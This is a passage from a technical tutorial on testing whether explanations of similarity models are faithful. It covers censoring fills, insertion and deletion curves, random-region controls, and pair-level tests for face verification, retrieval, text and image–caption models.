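Without the matching outlines it was 0.00, and for the two real dogs it was 0.21. The correction subtracts what each window contributes alone, but a match between outlines, like a match between contents, appears only when both windows are visible. Censoring only *y* removes the second window, although a dog-shaped window in *y* might still match the real outline of a dog in *x*.

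In the test by Hamilton and colleagues, the shape of the uncensored region can affect the score, because the query's object keeps its hand-traced outline. The superpixels of LIME and Kernel SHAP are also more likely to cut out a recognisable dog than the cells of a coarse grid, which may account for part of the two methods' lead. A tester can check for this by keeping the shapes of the two uncensored regions and filling them with unrelated textures. If the score stays high, the outlines are producing it. Building every method's region from the same coarse squares would reduce the advantage of a recognisable outline.

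Dropping tokens still leaves a transformer with a coarse version of the region's shape, because each remaining token keeps a label for its position. This qualifies Balasubramanian and Feizi's claim that dropping tokens makes a transformer insensitive to the mask's shape.

### Masks that contain the answer

An outline leaks information by accident, but a mask optimised against the model can change the output more directly, by forming a pattern the model happens to respond to. In *Classifier-Agnostic Saliency Map Extraction*, Żołna, Geras and Cho (2018) trained one network to produce masks that confuse a single fixed classifier, and another to do the same for a changing series of classifiers. They tested both on 37 classifiers with three kinds of picture. Masked-in pictures keep only the highlighted region, masked-out pictures remove it, and inpainted pictures fill the hole from nearby pixels.

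The first network's masks left plenty of the object visible, but most of the classifiers still failed on its masked-out pictures, apparently because of the pattern of holes. Simple inpainting restored much of the accuracy. Without that check, the failures would have suggested that the masks covered the important regions. Inpainting didn't help with the second network's masks, which covered the objects properly, and that network's masked-in pictures were also easier to classify. The first network's masks caused errors even in classifiers it had never been trained against, so testing an explanation on a second model wouldn't necessarily expose such a pattern.

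In a similarity test, the corresponding danger is that the patterns of the two masks raise the score. *Beyond Output Faithfulness* (2025) checks for this kind of effect in classifiers with a black-input test, which looks for evidence of the target class that arises without any image content. A tester could do the same for a pair by applying the two masks to blank or unrelated pictures.

The choice of which pixels to keep can also reveal the answer. Jethani, Sudarshan and colleagues (2021), in *Have We Learned to Explain?*, examined methods that train two networks together. A selector looks at the whole picture and chooses which pixels to keep, and a predictor receives only those pixels. One such method, L2X, kept a single pixel from each picture of a handwritten digit, and its predictor named the digit correctly 96.0% of the time. The value of one pixel doesn't contain enough information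 to do that. The selector had already recognised the digit and passed the answer to the predictor through the position of the pixel it kept.

To expose the code, Jethani and colleagues trained a separate evaluator, EVAL-X, on pictures with a random half of the pixels hidden. Because the masks were random, EVAL-X never learned to use a mask's shape as a clue. It correctly classified only 11.4% of the digits from L2X's pixels, about the same as guessing. REAL-X, their own method, scored 93.8% with its own predictor and 86.7% with EVAL-X. ROAR wouldn't reliably detect the problem, because it retrains a network on the explanation's own masks, and that network can learn the code.

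Puli, Nguyen and Ranganath (2024) give a general definition of encoding, based on conditional dependence, in *Explanations that reveal all through the definition of encoding*. Roughly, an explanation encodes the answer if knowing which parts it kept helps predict the answer even when you already know what those parts contain.

Without retraining, a similarity model is unlikely to interpret an arbitrary code like L2X's, but it may have learned to recognise outlines from ordinary pictures. An explanation method that sees both inputs could therefore choose regions with matching outlines when the model's original score is high and clashing outlines when it is low. The censored scores would then closely follow the original ones even if the contents of the regions contributed little to either.

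### Choosing a fill

The best starting point is dropping tokens or masking attention for a transformer, and layer masking for a convolutional network. If the tester can query the model but not change its calculations, filling the censored parts with the mean colour is usually safer than filling them with black. For molecules, generated fragments are suitable as long as the tester reports how often the generator fails.

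A fill is worth testing on its own before it is used to test explanations. Censoring a few small areas of plain background should hardly change the score. If it changes the score a lot, the model is reacting to the fill.

No fill avoids every problem, so a tester should report results under at least two fills that fail in different ways. Black and grey make a poor pair because both produce strange pictures with sharp outlines. Mean colour and blur are a better pair because mean colour removes all the content, while blur keeps the picture closer to normal. If a region keeps its score under both, leaked content can't explain the result under mean colour. Both fills can still leave a visible outline, so the check with unrelated textures is still necessary.

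A high score under blur and a low one under grey could mean that the blur left some censored content recognisable or that the grey disrupted the model. Dropping tokens or layer masking can help to show which. If two explanation methods swap ranks when the fill changes, the test hasn't shown that either is better. The tester should choose the fills before seeing any scores and publish both sets of scores, because someone who chooses afterwards could pick the fill that favours their own method.

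## How much to keep, which score to report and what to compare it with

After choosing a fill, the tester has to decide how much of the input to keep. Keeping the whole input always passes the test, so comparing two explanation methods is fair only if their regions cover the same area.

Hamilton and colleagues kept an area equal to that of the outlined object. Keeping a fixed share of every picture, such as 10%, is simpler, but that may be too little for a pair matched on a whole landscape and more than enough for one matched on a logo. Testing many sizes avoids relying on a single one.

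### Insertion and deletion curves

The insertion and deletion tests that Sammani and colleagues ran on pairs of images cover a range of sizes. The tester restores parts (insertion) or censors them (deletion) step by step, highest-ranked first, and plots the score after each step against the share of the picture restored or censored, from 0 to 1. The usual summary is the area under this curve, which should be high for insertion and low for deletion.

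Take the four-patch example again, with *x* left whole and a featureless fill in *y*. Suppose the explanation ranks the patches of *y* in the order grass, grass, dog, person. (An undefined cosine again counts as 0.)

| Patches restored or removed | 0 | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | Area |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Insertion | 0.00 | 0.74 | 0.74 | 0.93 | 0.86 | 0.71 |
| Deletion | 0.86 | 0.77 | 0.46 | 0.00 | 0.00 | 0.42 |

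The area is measured under the straight lines that join the points. For insertion, it is (0/2 + 0.74 + 0.74 + 0.93 + 0.86/2)/4, or 0.71.

Reversing the explanation's ranking would swap the two areas, giving 0.42 for insertion and 0.71 for deletion. *Evaluating Feature Attribution Methods in the Image Domain* (2022) points out that inserting the top *k* parts is the same as removing all the others. Each point on an insertion curve is therefore a censoring test for one size of highlighted region, provided that both curves use the same fill.

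The area averages over sizes that may not matter. If users will see only the top 10% of a heat map, the score at 10% is more relevant than the area, but the tester should report both.

The shape of a map also affects its scores. *Making Sense of Dependence* (2022) tested one method with coarser and finer grids on 1,000 ImageNet photographs. Finer grids gave sharper maps and better deletion scores, while coarser grids gave more spread-out maps and better insertion scores. The paper favors deletion because its early steps stay close to the original picture, whereas insertion starts from a black one.

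### Curves for X-rays and skin lesions

Hu, Vasu and Hoogs (2022), in *X-MIR*, adapted these curves from classification to medical image retrieval. They trained a network to give similar embeddings to images with the same diagnosis, using chest X-rays in one experiment and photographs of skin lesions in another. They altered only the retrieved image and measured its cosine similarity to the whole query, counting negative values as 0. Deletion replaced pixels with grey, and insertion restored sharp pixels to a blurred copy.

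They compared three kinds of heat map: occlusion, which is the sliding-square method of Dong and colleagues; attention, which uses gradients; and activation mapping, which compares the cells of the network's grid. As a control, they made the same maps using a network with random weights. The areas below are percentages, averaged over three training runs.

| Images and method | Insertion | Insertion, random weights | Deletion | Deletion, random weights |
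|---|---|---|---|---|
| X-rays, occlusion | 83.2 | 78.0 | 64.8 | 71.6 |
| X-rays, attention | 85.4 | 79.2 | 67.6 | 74.6 |
| X-rays, activation mapping | 85.5 | 79.1 | 67.5 | 74.5 |
| Skin, occlusion | 75.8 | 71.0 | 58.2 | 60.3 |
| Skin, attention | 75.1 | 72.1 | 56.8 | 61.4 |
| Skin, activation mapping | 75.2 | 72.1 | 56.6 | 61.1 |

The trained network's maps did better in all 12 comparisons, by between 2.1 and 7.0 points. Hu and colleagues conclude that the curves are suitable for judging heat maps of similarity. The control also shows that little of each area depends on the explanation. For example, a map from the trained network got an insertion area of 83.2, but one from an untrained network got 78.0, probably because the blurred copy already resembled the query. Like the scrambling check on the crop-disease classifier, this control doesn't test whether a randomly placed region would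 have done as well.

Which method is best also depends on which of the two curves is used. On the X-rays, occlusion has the best deletion area and the worst insertion area, and on the skin lesions it is the other way round. Occlusion maps are finer than the others, which could explain the X-ray result but not the skin result.

Such disagreements aren't always due to noise. Shanklin, Němeček and Biega (2026), in *Navigating Disagreement Among Criteria for Evaluating Explanation Faithfulness*, prove that a measure of sufficiency and a measure of necessity can rank the same two explanations of the same output in opposite orders. They argue that choosing a measure means choosing what the explanation is supposed to show, and that the choice must be justified by the setting in which people will use it. For a similarity model, both the score and the direction of the test need this justification.

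### Similarity and the range it can move in

The simplest score to report is the censored similarity. But some networks give high scores to every pair, which made the Pascal VOC results hard to interpret. Dividing the censored similarity by the uncensored similarity doesn't fully solve this.

A better measure also uses the score with everything censored. Let *s* be the score of the whole pair, $s_S$ the score when one input keeps only the highlighted region, and $s_\varnothing$ the score when that input is fully censored. The share of the similarity that the region retains is

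$$\frac{s_S-s_\varnothing}{s-s_\varnothing}$$

Suppose a pair scores 0.80 whole and 0.72 after censoring, a ratio of 0.90. If the fully censored input scores 0.20, the region has retained 0.52 of the available 0.60, or 87%. If it scores 0.70, the region has retained only 0.02 of 0.10, or 20%. (With the same plain fill in both inputs, $s_\varnothing$ is 1 and the formula breaks down, so it suits one-sided censoring.)

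*Evaluating and Characterizing Human Rationales* (2020) made a similar correction for text classifiers. In a collection of online comments labelled as personal attacks or not, the harmless comments had few or no highlighted words, yet these highlights seemed highly sufficient. After correction, they were barely more informative than an empty text. Comparisons between networks also need a correction of this kind, so *Disentangling Visual Transformers* proposes normalizing the areas under insertion and deletion curves.

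The available range also differs between pairs. Meijer and Bos (2025), in *Explainable embeddings with Distance Explainer*, explain the distance between two embeddings by covering random parts of one picture and finding which masks move it closest to or furthest from the other picture. They tested their maps by deleting pixels in order and recording the cosine distance, which is 1 minus the cosine similarity. For two pictures of bees, deleting the pixels that made them alike raised the distance almost to its maximum after about 15% of the pixels were gone. Deleting pixels in random order changed the distance little until 55% were gone.

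When the other picture showed a fly, deleting the most fly-like pixels changed the distance about as little as deleting random ones. This doesn't mean the map was wrong, because the two pictures had hardly any similarity to lose. The embeddings were a classifier's probabilities for 1,000 classes, and the classifier gave the bee picture a high probability of being a bee. These are only two pairs, but the reasoning applies generally, so a test of why two inputs are similar should use pairs that the model scores as similar.

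### Whether two faces still match

A face verification system accepts a pair if its similarity is above a threshold, so users may care only about whether the pair stays above it. In *Towards Visual Saliency Explanations of Face Verification*, Lu, Xu and Ebrahimi (2024) masked or restored a share of the pixels at each step and plotted the system's accuracy. Their method, CorrRISE, covers random patches of one face at a time and correlates each pixel's visibility with the similarity score. It had the best areas under these curves on all three photo collections they tried.

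They used only pairs that showed the same person, because some of the methods couldn't explain mismatches. A system that accepted every pair would be 100% accurate on such a test, so the test can't reveal masks that make strangers match. *Efficient Explainable Face Verification based on Similarity Score Argument Backpropagation* (2023) avoids this by reporting false matches and false non-matches separately. It starts from photographs with patches added to the faces and uses the explanation to decide which pixels to restore, 5% at a time. The threshold comes from the unaltered photographs and stays fixed. Refitting it to the censored pictures could hide the damage.

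*Faces in Focus* (Borsukiewicz, Diallo and colleagues, 2026) tests whether a region matters to a person's identity and not just to one pair of photographs. The researchers averaged the maps for each person, masked the same 1% of pixels in all of that person's photographs and measured recognition accuracy, which was about 97% without masks. Both studies used the Labeled Faces in the Wild collection, so we can compare the three methods they share. Lower numbers are better except for insertion.

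| Method | Deletion area, Lu and colleagues | Insertion area, Lu and colleagues | Accuracy with 1% masked, Borsukiewicz and colleagues |
|---|---|---|---|
| Grad-CAM | 50.7% | 65.0% | 85.1% |
| Grad-CAM++ | 46.4% | 68.0% | 62.2% |
| CorrRISE | 23.3% | 85.7% | 95.4% |

CorrRISE is clearly the best method on pairs and the worst with shared masks. Both results can hold because a region can explain why two particular photographs match without mattering in a third. But the shared-mask comparison also favoured Grad-CAM++, because Borsukiewicz and colleagues tuned Grad-CAM++ on these collections and left CorrRISE at its published settings. They also didn't try random masks of the same size, and in an earlier round Grad-CAM++'s masks did almost no damage when blur was used as the fill. Some of the effect may therefore come from the pattern of plain-coloured pixels.

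Their results do show that similarity can fall while most decisions stay correct. Earlier work had judged a method based on LayerCAM, another kind of heat map, by how far its masks lowered the cosine similarity. In the new test, accuracy was still 95.8% with LayerCAM's masks, and the researchers conclude that a fall in cosine similarity isn't enough to show that a region matters. Decisions are also an imperfect measure, because a tiny change can move a pair from just above the threshold to below it, while a pair far above the threshold can lose most of its similarity and stay above it.

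### Whether the right item still comes first

A search engine's users see a ranking, and a similarity score can stay the same while the ranking collapses. Suppose we censor a query but leave the collection whole, with these invented results:

| Item | Score with whole query | Score with censored query |
|---|---|---|
| Right item | 0.80 | 0.80 |
| Best of the others | 0.74 | 0.88 |
| 39th best of the others | 0.61 | 0.81 |
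| 40th best of the others | 0.60 | 0.79 |

The right item still scores 0.80, so it passes a test of similarity perfectly. But every other score has risen, and the item has fallen from first place to fortieth. The highlighted region might be a patch of sky that resembles half the collection, which makes the pair similar but doesn't explain why the search engine ranked this item first. Conversely, the right item can drop to 0.50 and stay first because the other scores drop further.

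This can happen only if the tester censors the query. Censoring only the retrieved item leaves every other score unchanged, so the item keeps first place as long as it scores above the runner-up.

*Grad-ECLIP* (2025) tests its explanations of CLIP by adding or removing 0.5% of an image's pixels at a time, for 100 steps, and recording how often the right image or caption from MS COCO ranks first or in the top five. The curves therefore stop when half the pixels have changed. Rankings depend on the collection as well as the model, since an item that stays first among 100 dissimilar pictures may not stay first among a million. A report should state the size of the collection and how similar the closest competitors are to the right item.

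### Random regions of the same size and shape

These scores mean little without a comparison. The most important comparison, which the Pascal VOC results lacked, is with randomly chosen regions.

The random regions should match the highlighted one in shape as well as size. In *Transparency Techniques for Neural Networks trained on Writer Identification and Writer Verification*, Pundy, Peer and Kleber (2025) compared heat maps of handwriting with random pixels. They deleted or inserted ink in one copy of a text sample and measured its similarity to the intact copy. For networks trained to identify writers, one type of map beat random insertion in at least 97% of cases on every network and collection, but beat random deletion in at most 26%.

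Taken alone, the insertion result suggests that the map is excellent, and the deletion result suggests that it is terrible. They probably conflict because the highlighted region is a single patch and the random pixels are scattered. Pundy and colleagues suggest that deleting scattered pixels damages handwriting more than deleting one area, because the network can still use the untouched text elsewhere. This would also explain the insertion result, since a patch of intact handwriting is more legible than the same amount of ink scattered over the page. A fairer control would move the highlighted patch to a random position, perhaps after rotating or mirroring it, and repeat this many times. This control is most informative for small regions, because a random region that covers 40% of the picture will also cover about 40% of the highlighted one on average.

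### Other controls

Randomly placed regions are too easy to beat if the subject is usually in the middle of the picture, because a map that always highlighted the centre would beat them without using the model. To rule this out, the tester can take the highlighted region from an unrelated pair and apply it to the current one. *What do different evaluation metrics tell us about saliency models?* (2016) describes a measure from eye-movement research that uses the same idea. Because people tend to look at the centre of a picture, the measure compares the places where they looked in one picture with the places where they looked in others. A model that predicts only the centre then scores 0.5, the same as chance.

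Censoring everything gives the score that the fill produces by itself. The tester also needs the control with mismatched pairs, which applies the same masks to two dissimilar inputs, to find out whether the masks create similarity when part of each input is visible. Lu and colleagues mask one face at a time when they make their maps because, they say, a face verification system will accept two unrelated faces as a match if both are masked.

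If the object's true outline is available, testing the outlined object too helps to explain a poor score for the highlighted region. If the outlined object scores well and the highlighted region doesn't, the explanation has probably missed something that the model can use. If the outlined object does no better than a random region, either the model doesn't rely on the object or the test isn't sensitive enough to show that it does. A highlighted region can also score higher than the outlined object, since the model may rely on the surroundings as well.

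Kuturin, Sotnikov and colleagues (2026), in *Explaining AI-Image Detection*, set a rule for accepting heat maps. Their model detects AI-generated photographs, but the rule also works for models that compare pairs. They compared each map with three controls: random noise, a blob in the centre and a drawing of the picture's edges. Deleting the highlighted region must change the score more than deleting the region chosen by the best control, and the confidence interval for the difference must lie above zero. Several test pictures came from the same scene and so weren't independent, which is why they calculated the interval by resampling whole scenes. A similarity test has the same problem when one query appears in many pairs.

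Kuturin and colleagues compared 17 maps with the random control. Twelve beat it on photographs partly edited with AI, and eight beat it on fully generated ones. No map beat it with an earlier version of the detector, which called 96 of 100 edited photographs real and so, as with the bee and the fly, gave scores that had little room to fall. They add that a map can beat every control and still not be faithful, and that failing to beat them in a small sample doesn't prove a map is uninformative.

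### Masking the residues of allergens

Yao, Song and colleagues (2026) give a good example of the random control in *Residue-Level Attributions in Protein Language Models Do Not Recover Allergen Epitopes*. They examined a classifier that predicts whether a protein causes allergies, and ranked each protein's residues with Integrated Gradients, which adds up the classifier's sensitivity along a path from a blank input to the real one. They then masked the top 40% of residues and compared the drop in the prediction with the drop after masking a random 40% of the same protein. This tests whether the top residues are necessary, but the same comparison works when the tester keeps those residues and masks the rest.

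The main analysis used 46 proteins that the classifier confidently called allergens. Each protein had both a guided and a random result, so the researchers used a paired Wilcoxon test, which ranks the differences by size and checks whether they mostly go in one direction. The guided masks disrupted the predictions more (*p* ≈ 2 × 10⁻⁹). Across all 61 allergens in the test set, guided masking lowered the predicted probability by 0.238 on average, while random masking raised it by 0.023.

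The 40% figure came from trying nine sizes on the same proteins and choosing the one at which the most proteins passed. This probably makes the effect look somewhat larger than it would on new proteins. This choice can't account for a *p*-value that small, but choosing the size on a separate set of proteins would have removed the doubt.

A small *p*-value doesn't mean a large effect. In the face recognition study, every method's masks lowered accuracy with *p* below 0.001, including LayerCAM's, which lowered it by about one percentage point. Borsukiewicz and colleagues therefore also reported Cohen's *d*, the average difference divided by its spread, which was 0.10 for LayerCAM and 1.39 for Grad-CAM++.

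The allergen maps passed the masking test but did not pick out known epitopes, the stretches of an allergen that the immune system recognises. If the classifier had learned to find epitopes, the top-ranked residues should often have been in them. The chance that a residue inside an epitope outranked one outside was 0.476 for Integrated Gradients and 0.501 for random scores. An extra component trained directly on epitopes reached 0.634, so it was possible to learn something about where they are.

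Yao and colleagues also replaced each residue with every alternative. The predictions seemed to depend on general chemical properties, such as electric charge, and were slightly more sensitive to replacements outside the epitopes than inside them. The list of known epitopes is incomplete, so some of the highlighted residues may belong to undiscovered ones. Still, the simplest reading is that the explanation was right about the classifier, which recognised allergens without identifying their epitopes. Altering the highlighted residues to make a food safer might therefore change the prediction without reducing allergic reactions.

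### A procedure for running the test

1. Write down what the explanation is supposed to explain, and choose the main score to match. Use the retained share for a similarity, the threshold for a decision and the rank for a search result.
2. Choose the sizes, two fills that fail in different ways and the controls before looking at any results. If something needs tuning, tune it on separate pairs.
3. Select pairs that the model scores well above unrelated ones, and record their uncensored scores. Add some dissimilar pairs for step 7.
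4. Turn every method's explanation into regions on the same grid, covering the same shares of the input, for example 5%, 10%, 20% and 40%.
5. Keep the highlighted region in one input, censor the rest of it and leave the other input whole. Record the score, then swap the roles of the two inputs. For rankings, censor the query and search the whole collection again.
6. If the explanation matches parts with each other, also censor both inputs. Take the score with both parts visible, subtract the two scores with only one part visible, and add the score with neither.
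7. Repeat the test with the highlighted shape moved to at least 100 random positions, with a region borrowed from an unrelated pair, with everything censored and, if available, with the object's true outline. Apply the original masks to a dissimilar pair as well.
8. Remove the highlighted region instead of keeping it, and compare the change with the change from removing the random regions.
9. For each pair, subtract the score of the random and borrowed regions from the score of the highlighted one. Report the average difference and a confidence interval, resampling by query if queries repeat.
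10. Accept the region as sufficient only if it retains most of the similarity, beats the better of those two controls under both fills, and the masks don't make dissimilar pairs look alike. Publish the scores at every size, including those for pairs that failed.

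## Keeping pairs of parts in text and image–caption models

Most of the tests so far censored pictures. Censored words need a different fill, and explanations of text usually contain several pairs, such as a word in one sentence and a word in another, or a word in a caption and a region of a photograph. A test that keeps every part in these pairs also keeps other matches between those parts, so a high score doesn't show that the explanation paired them correctly.

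### Deleting words or masking them

The simplest way to censor a word is to delete it. This leaves nothing for the other sentence to match, but it shifts the words that follow and puts words side by side that were originally apart. Replacing the word with a mask token, a special symbol that stands for a hidden word, leaves the others in place. BERT, a language model from Google, was trained to predict masked words from their context, so its training included this symbol. But that training masked only about 15% of the tokens, while a test that keeps a few words may mask 90%. Mask tokens in both sentences can also match each other, as grey patches do.

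A third option is attention masking, which Baniecki and colleagues use for captions. It leaves the markers at the start and end of the text in place.

None of these methods preserves grammar or context. For example, if a tester keeps only "bank" and "river" from the sentence "The bank refused the loan after the river flooded its branch," the model may well treat the bank as the side of a river. Removing the other words changes the embeddings of the two that remain. As Opitz and colleagues point out, a word's embedding in the last layer also contains information from the words around it, so matching two embeddings is not the same as matching two input words.

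A sentence with words removed can still get a high similarity score even if it no longer makes sense. Opitz and colleagues cite one study in which similarity scores depended more on shared nouns than on shared verbs, and another in which most search models did no better than chance at ranking documents that differed only by a negation. With models like these, a few remaining nouns may be enough to keep the score high.

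### Sentence pairs with known matches

*Explaining Text Similarity in Transformer Models* (Vasileiou and Eberle, 2024) tested explanations of sentence similarity in two ways. The first used a task in which the words that should match were known, which was counting the nouns that two sentences share. Vasileiou and Eberle trained a BERT-based model to do this on sentence pairs from STSb, a standard similarity benchmark. On new pairs, its predictions had a rank correlation of 0.89 with the true counts.

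A correct explanation should give high scores to pairs of identical nouns and nothing to other pairs. Vasileiou and Eberle measured the cosine similarity between each method's table of matches and this ideal table:

| Method | Average agreement with the true matches |
|---|---|
| BiLRP | 0.81 |
| Comparing token embeddings directly | 0.67 |
| Hessian × Product | 0.62 |

Hessian × Product multiplies the two input features by the score's second derivative with respect to them. Comparing the embeddings mostly paired identical words, whether or not they were nouns. BiLRP was better at ignoring words that weren't nouns.

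This is one of the few tests that check the pairings themselves. However, the ideal table describes the task and may not describe the model, whose typical error on new pairs was almost one noun (a mean squared error of 0.87). Some of BiLRP's disagreement with the table could therefore correctly reflect the model's mistakes.

Their second test used ordinary similarity models and real sentence pairs. For each word, they added up its scores with all the words in the other sentence. They then started from an empty sentence and restored the words from highest to lowest total, 4% at a time, measuring how far the sentence's embedding was from its original position. They repeated this for the other sentence and averaged the areas under the curves. A smaller area means that the embedding recovered faster. The table shows the results for 1,379 STSb pairs:

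| Model | Random order | Token embeddings | Hessian × Product | BiLRP |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| BERT | 10.28 | 10.86 | 10.97 | 7.80 |
| Multilingual BERT | 6.16 | 5.98 | 5.82 | 4.92 |
| SBERT | 17.19 | 16.94 | 17.20 | 14.52 |
| SGPT | 24.41 | 23.65 | 23.22 | 22.70 |

SBERT and SGPT are tuned to compare sentences. BiLRP had the smallest area for all four models, both here and on 100 pairs of biomedical sentences, and its lead over every other method was statistically significant. Its advantage over a random order ranged from 24% for BERT to 7% for SGPT. The other two methods were sometimes worse than random.

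The second test doesn't check pairings, because adding up each word's scores turns the table into two heat maps. It also measures how closely each sentence's embedding returns to its original position, rather than the pair's similarity. If an embedding returns fully, so does its similarity to every other sentence, so passing is strong evidence that the highlighted words are sufficient. Failing is weaker evidence that they aren't. Two long sentences might score as similar only because both mention leukemia, and restoring that word could bring back most of their similarity while leaving both embeddings far from where they started. A method could also do very well on this test by ignoring the other sentence and ranking words by their effect on the embedding.

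### Token pairs and span pairs

Sun, Atanasova and Augenstein (2024) extended the sufficiency test to pairs in *Evaluating Input Feature Explanations through a Unified Diagnostic Evaluation Framework*. They tested classifiers that take two texts, not similarity models. The classifiers decided whether a hypothesis follows from a premise (on the SNLI dataset) or checked a claim against evidence (on FEVER). Sun's 2026 doctoral thesis, *Enhancing Understanding of Language Models with Varied Explanations*, reprints the study and gives an example in which the most important single tokens are "Rodney", "California" and "USA". That list can't show that the "Rodney" in the claim corresponds to the "Rodney" in the evidence.

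The study compared three kinds of explanation: single tokens, pairs of tokens with one from each text, and pairs of spans, which are runs of neighbouring words. An algorithm found the spans by grouping tokens that had high pair scores with one another. The test kept the tokens in the highest-ranked explanations, replaced all others with mask tokens and checked whether the classifier gave the same label.

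A span pair contains more words than a token pair, so keeping the top three of each would be unfair. Sun and colleagues count the different tokens in the top span pairs and let each of the other methods keep the same number. If the top three span pairs contain 11 different tokens, the single-token method keeps its top 11 tokens, and the token-pair method adds pairs until they contain 11 different tokens.

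There were 12 comparisons, covering two models, two datasets and three ways of scoring tokens. Span pairs were the most sufficient in seven and single tokens in three. In the corresponding test of necessity, span pairs never came first. (The formula for sufficiency counts unchanged labels, so higher is better, but the captions of the detailed charts describe lower as better. Anyone reusing the numbers should check which quantity the charts show.)

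Sun and colleagues think span pairs succeed because they are coherent, with neighbouring words giving the model more information than scattered ones. That seems right, but it means span pairs could do better even if the explanation had matched them wrongly. On FEVER, neither kind of pair explanation reliably beat the random baseline, while single tokens always did.

The test equalises only the number of tokens. Sun and colleagues acknowledge that it flattens the pairs into a plain set of tokens. Their comparison with human annotations on SNLI shows that flattening can hide how much better a method is than random choices. When they scored the flattened tokens, the best span-pair method for BERT agreed with people at 78.3%, and random choices at 77.0%. When they scored the pairs, the figures were 57.4% and 33.8%. Agreement with people measures plausibility, not faithfulness, but the sufficiency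 test discards the same information about which parts were paired.

### Why keeping the parts does not isolate the pairs

Suppose an explanation matches *a* with *c* and *b* with *d*, where *a* and *b* are parts of one input and *c* and *d* are parts of the other. Keeping all four parts keeps these matches, but also *a*–*d* and *b*–*c*. With ten pairs that share no parts, the kept parts can form 100 matches between the inputs, only ten of which are in the explanation.

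The two invented tables for people playing with dogs show the consequence. In the original model, people match people and dogs match dogs. In the altered one, which matches by position, people match dogs. If the score is simply the sum of the matches between visible parts, and the fill adds nothing, the results are:

| Parts kept | Original model | Altered model |
|---|---|---|
| Person and dog in both pictures | 0.62 | 0.62 |
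| Person in both | 0.30 | 0.04 |
| Dog in both | 0.28 | 0.02 |
| Person in query, dog in retrieved picture | 0.02 | 0.28 |
| Dog in query, person in retrieved picture | 0.02 | 0.28 |

An explanation that names person–person and dog–dog keeps 0.62 of the original 0.80 in both models. The named pairs supply 0.58 of that 0.62 in the original model but 0.06 in the altered one, where the crossed pairs supply the rest. The test therefore gives the same score to a correct explanation and to one that is almost entirely wrong.

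The same thing happens with "The dog chased the cat" and "The cat chased the dog". The tester keeps the same four words whether the explanation matches each animal with itself or with the other animal in the same grammatical role.

Censoring can't remove a match without removing one of its parts, but a tester can compare the named pairs with the crossed ones. Writing *s*(*a*, *c*) for the score when only *a* and *c* are visible, the comparison is

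$$D=s(a,c)+s(b,d)-s(a,d)-s(b,c)$$

This gives 0.30 + 0.28 − 0.02 − 0.02 = 0.54 for the original model and −0.50 for the altered one. Each part appears once with a plus sign and once with a minus sign, so anything it adds by itself cancels. If the parts are the same size, matches between the fills cancel too.

For text, removing the parts is better than keeping them because most of the sentence stays intact. In the original model, removing the person from both pictures leaves a score of 0.40, and removing the dog from both leaves 0.44. Removing the person from either picture and the dog from the other leaves 0.15. The same calculation again gives 0.54. The calculation is exact only when the score is a sum of matches, so for a real model it gives an estimate.

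### Tables of matches for images and captions

Explanations of CLIP's scores also need pairs. Moeller and colleagues derive theirs from the correction used earlier for the two dogs, applied to whole inputs. Let *a* be the image, *b* the caption, $r_a$ a black image and $r_b$ a text of padding tokens, which are fillers without content. If *g* and *h* are the image and text encoders, then

$$f(a,b)-f(r_a,b)-f(a,r_b)+f(r_a,r_b)=\big(g(a)-g(r_a)\big)\cdot\big(h(b)-h(r_b)\big)$$

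The method then divides each bracket among the input's features. For each feature, it averages the embedding's sensitivity to that feature along a straight line from the blank input to the real one, then multiplies the average by the change in the feature to get its share of the bracket. The score for a pair of image and text features is the dot product of their shares. Adding up the scores for the features within each patch and word gives a table of patches against words, and a user can select a phrase to see which parts of the picture it matched.

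Moeller and colleagues applied this method to captioned photographs with boxes around the objects and found that CLIP models match words with the right regions and lower the score for mismatches. How well the models did this varied greatly between kinds of object.

FIxLIP, the method of Baniecki and colleagues, needs only the model's scores. It masks random sets of patches and words and fits a formula that predicts the similarity when only the set *M* is visible:

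$$\hat\nu(M)=e_0+\sum_{i\in M}e_i+\sum_{\{i,j\}\subseteq M}e_{ij}$$

Here $e_0$ is a constant, $e_i$ is the score of a single part, and $e_{ij}$ is the score of a pair, whose parts may come from the same input or from different ones. The two encoders run independently, so 1,000 masked images and 1,000 masked captions give a million scores from only 2,000 encodings. Each part stays visible with a chosen probability *p*. When *p* is 0.7, the formula is fitted mostly to lightly masked inputs.

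The pairs can show matches that would be hard to guess from a heat map. For one photograph, the strongest match was between "doll" in the caption and a patch where "dollar" was written.

### Insertion and deletion with pairs

Baniecki and colleagues adapted insertion and deletion curves to explanations that include pairs. Ranking single parts no longer works, because the best set of two parts may not contain the best single part. Suppose the word "grass" scores 0.08, the word "dog" 0.05 and the dog in the picture 0.04, and the last two score another 0.30 as a pair. The best single part is "grass", but the best set of two is the word "dog" and the dog in the picture, which total 0.39.

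For each set size, the test searches for the sets of parts from both inputs with the highest and lowest predicted scores. Trying every set would take too long, so the search adds parts one at a time from many starting points. The model then scores the chosen sets, and the result is the area between the two curves of model score against set size. A random explanation gets 0 on average.

Wrong pairings lower the score on this test, especially for small sets. In the example with people and dogs, the best set of two in the original table is the two people, which scores 0.30. Someone who used the altered table to explain the original model would keep a person and a dog, which scores 0.02. Larger sets also contain more of the crossed matches, so the choice of pairs matters less.

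On 1,000 photographs and captions from MS COCO, FIxLIP had larger areas for CLIP than either Grad-ECLIP, which scores single parts, or the method of Moeller and colleagues. Some of this lead comes from the test's design, because FIxLIP learns from masked pairs, as LIME and Kernel SHAP did in the original test. Moeller and colleagues' method leaves out single parts and pairs within one input, which Baniecki and colleagues think explains its poor result. That criticism is fair if the aim is to predict the scores of masked inputs, but not if the aim is to find which words match which regions.

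The results also depend on the setting *p*. FIxLIP did better with *p* at 0.7 when less than half the input was missing, and with *p* at 0.3 when more was missing. However, explanations fitted to lightly masked inputs predicted heavily masked ones much better than the reverse, which favours the higher setting when only one can be used.

### The pointing game

The pointing game checks the pairings without censoring anything. Baniecki and colleagues joined four labelled ImageNet photographs into a grid, such as a banana, a cat, a tractor and a ball, and wrote a caption naming one to four of the objects. A positive score between a word and its own photograph counts as correct, and so does a negative score between a word and any of the other photographs. The result is the sum of the correct scores divided by the sum of all the scores, ignoring signs. If "banana" scores 0.6 with the banana, −0.2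 with the tractor, 0.2 with the cat and 0 with the ball, the result is (0.6 + 0.2)/1.0, or 0.8.

These are the averages for the smaller of two CLIP models:

| Method | One object named | Two | Four |
|---|---|---|---|
| Grad-ECLIP (single parts) | 0.68 | 0.45 | 0.28 |
| Shapley values (single parts) | 0.70 | 0.56 | 0.37 |
| Moeller and colleagues (pairs) | 0.73 | 0.88 | 0.92 |
| FIxLIP with *p* = 0.7 (pairs) | 0.83 | 0.81 | 0.85 |

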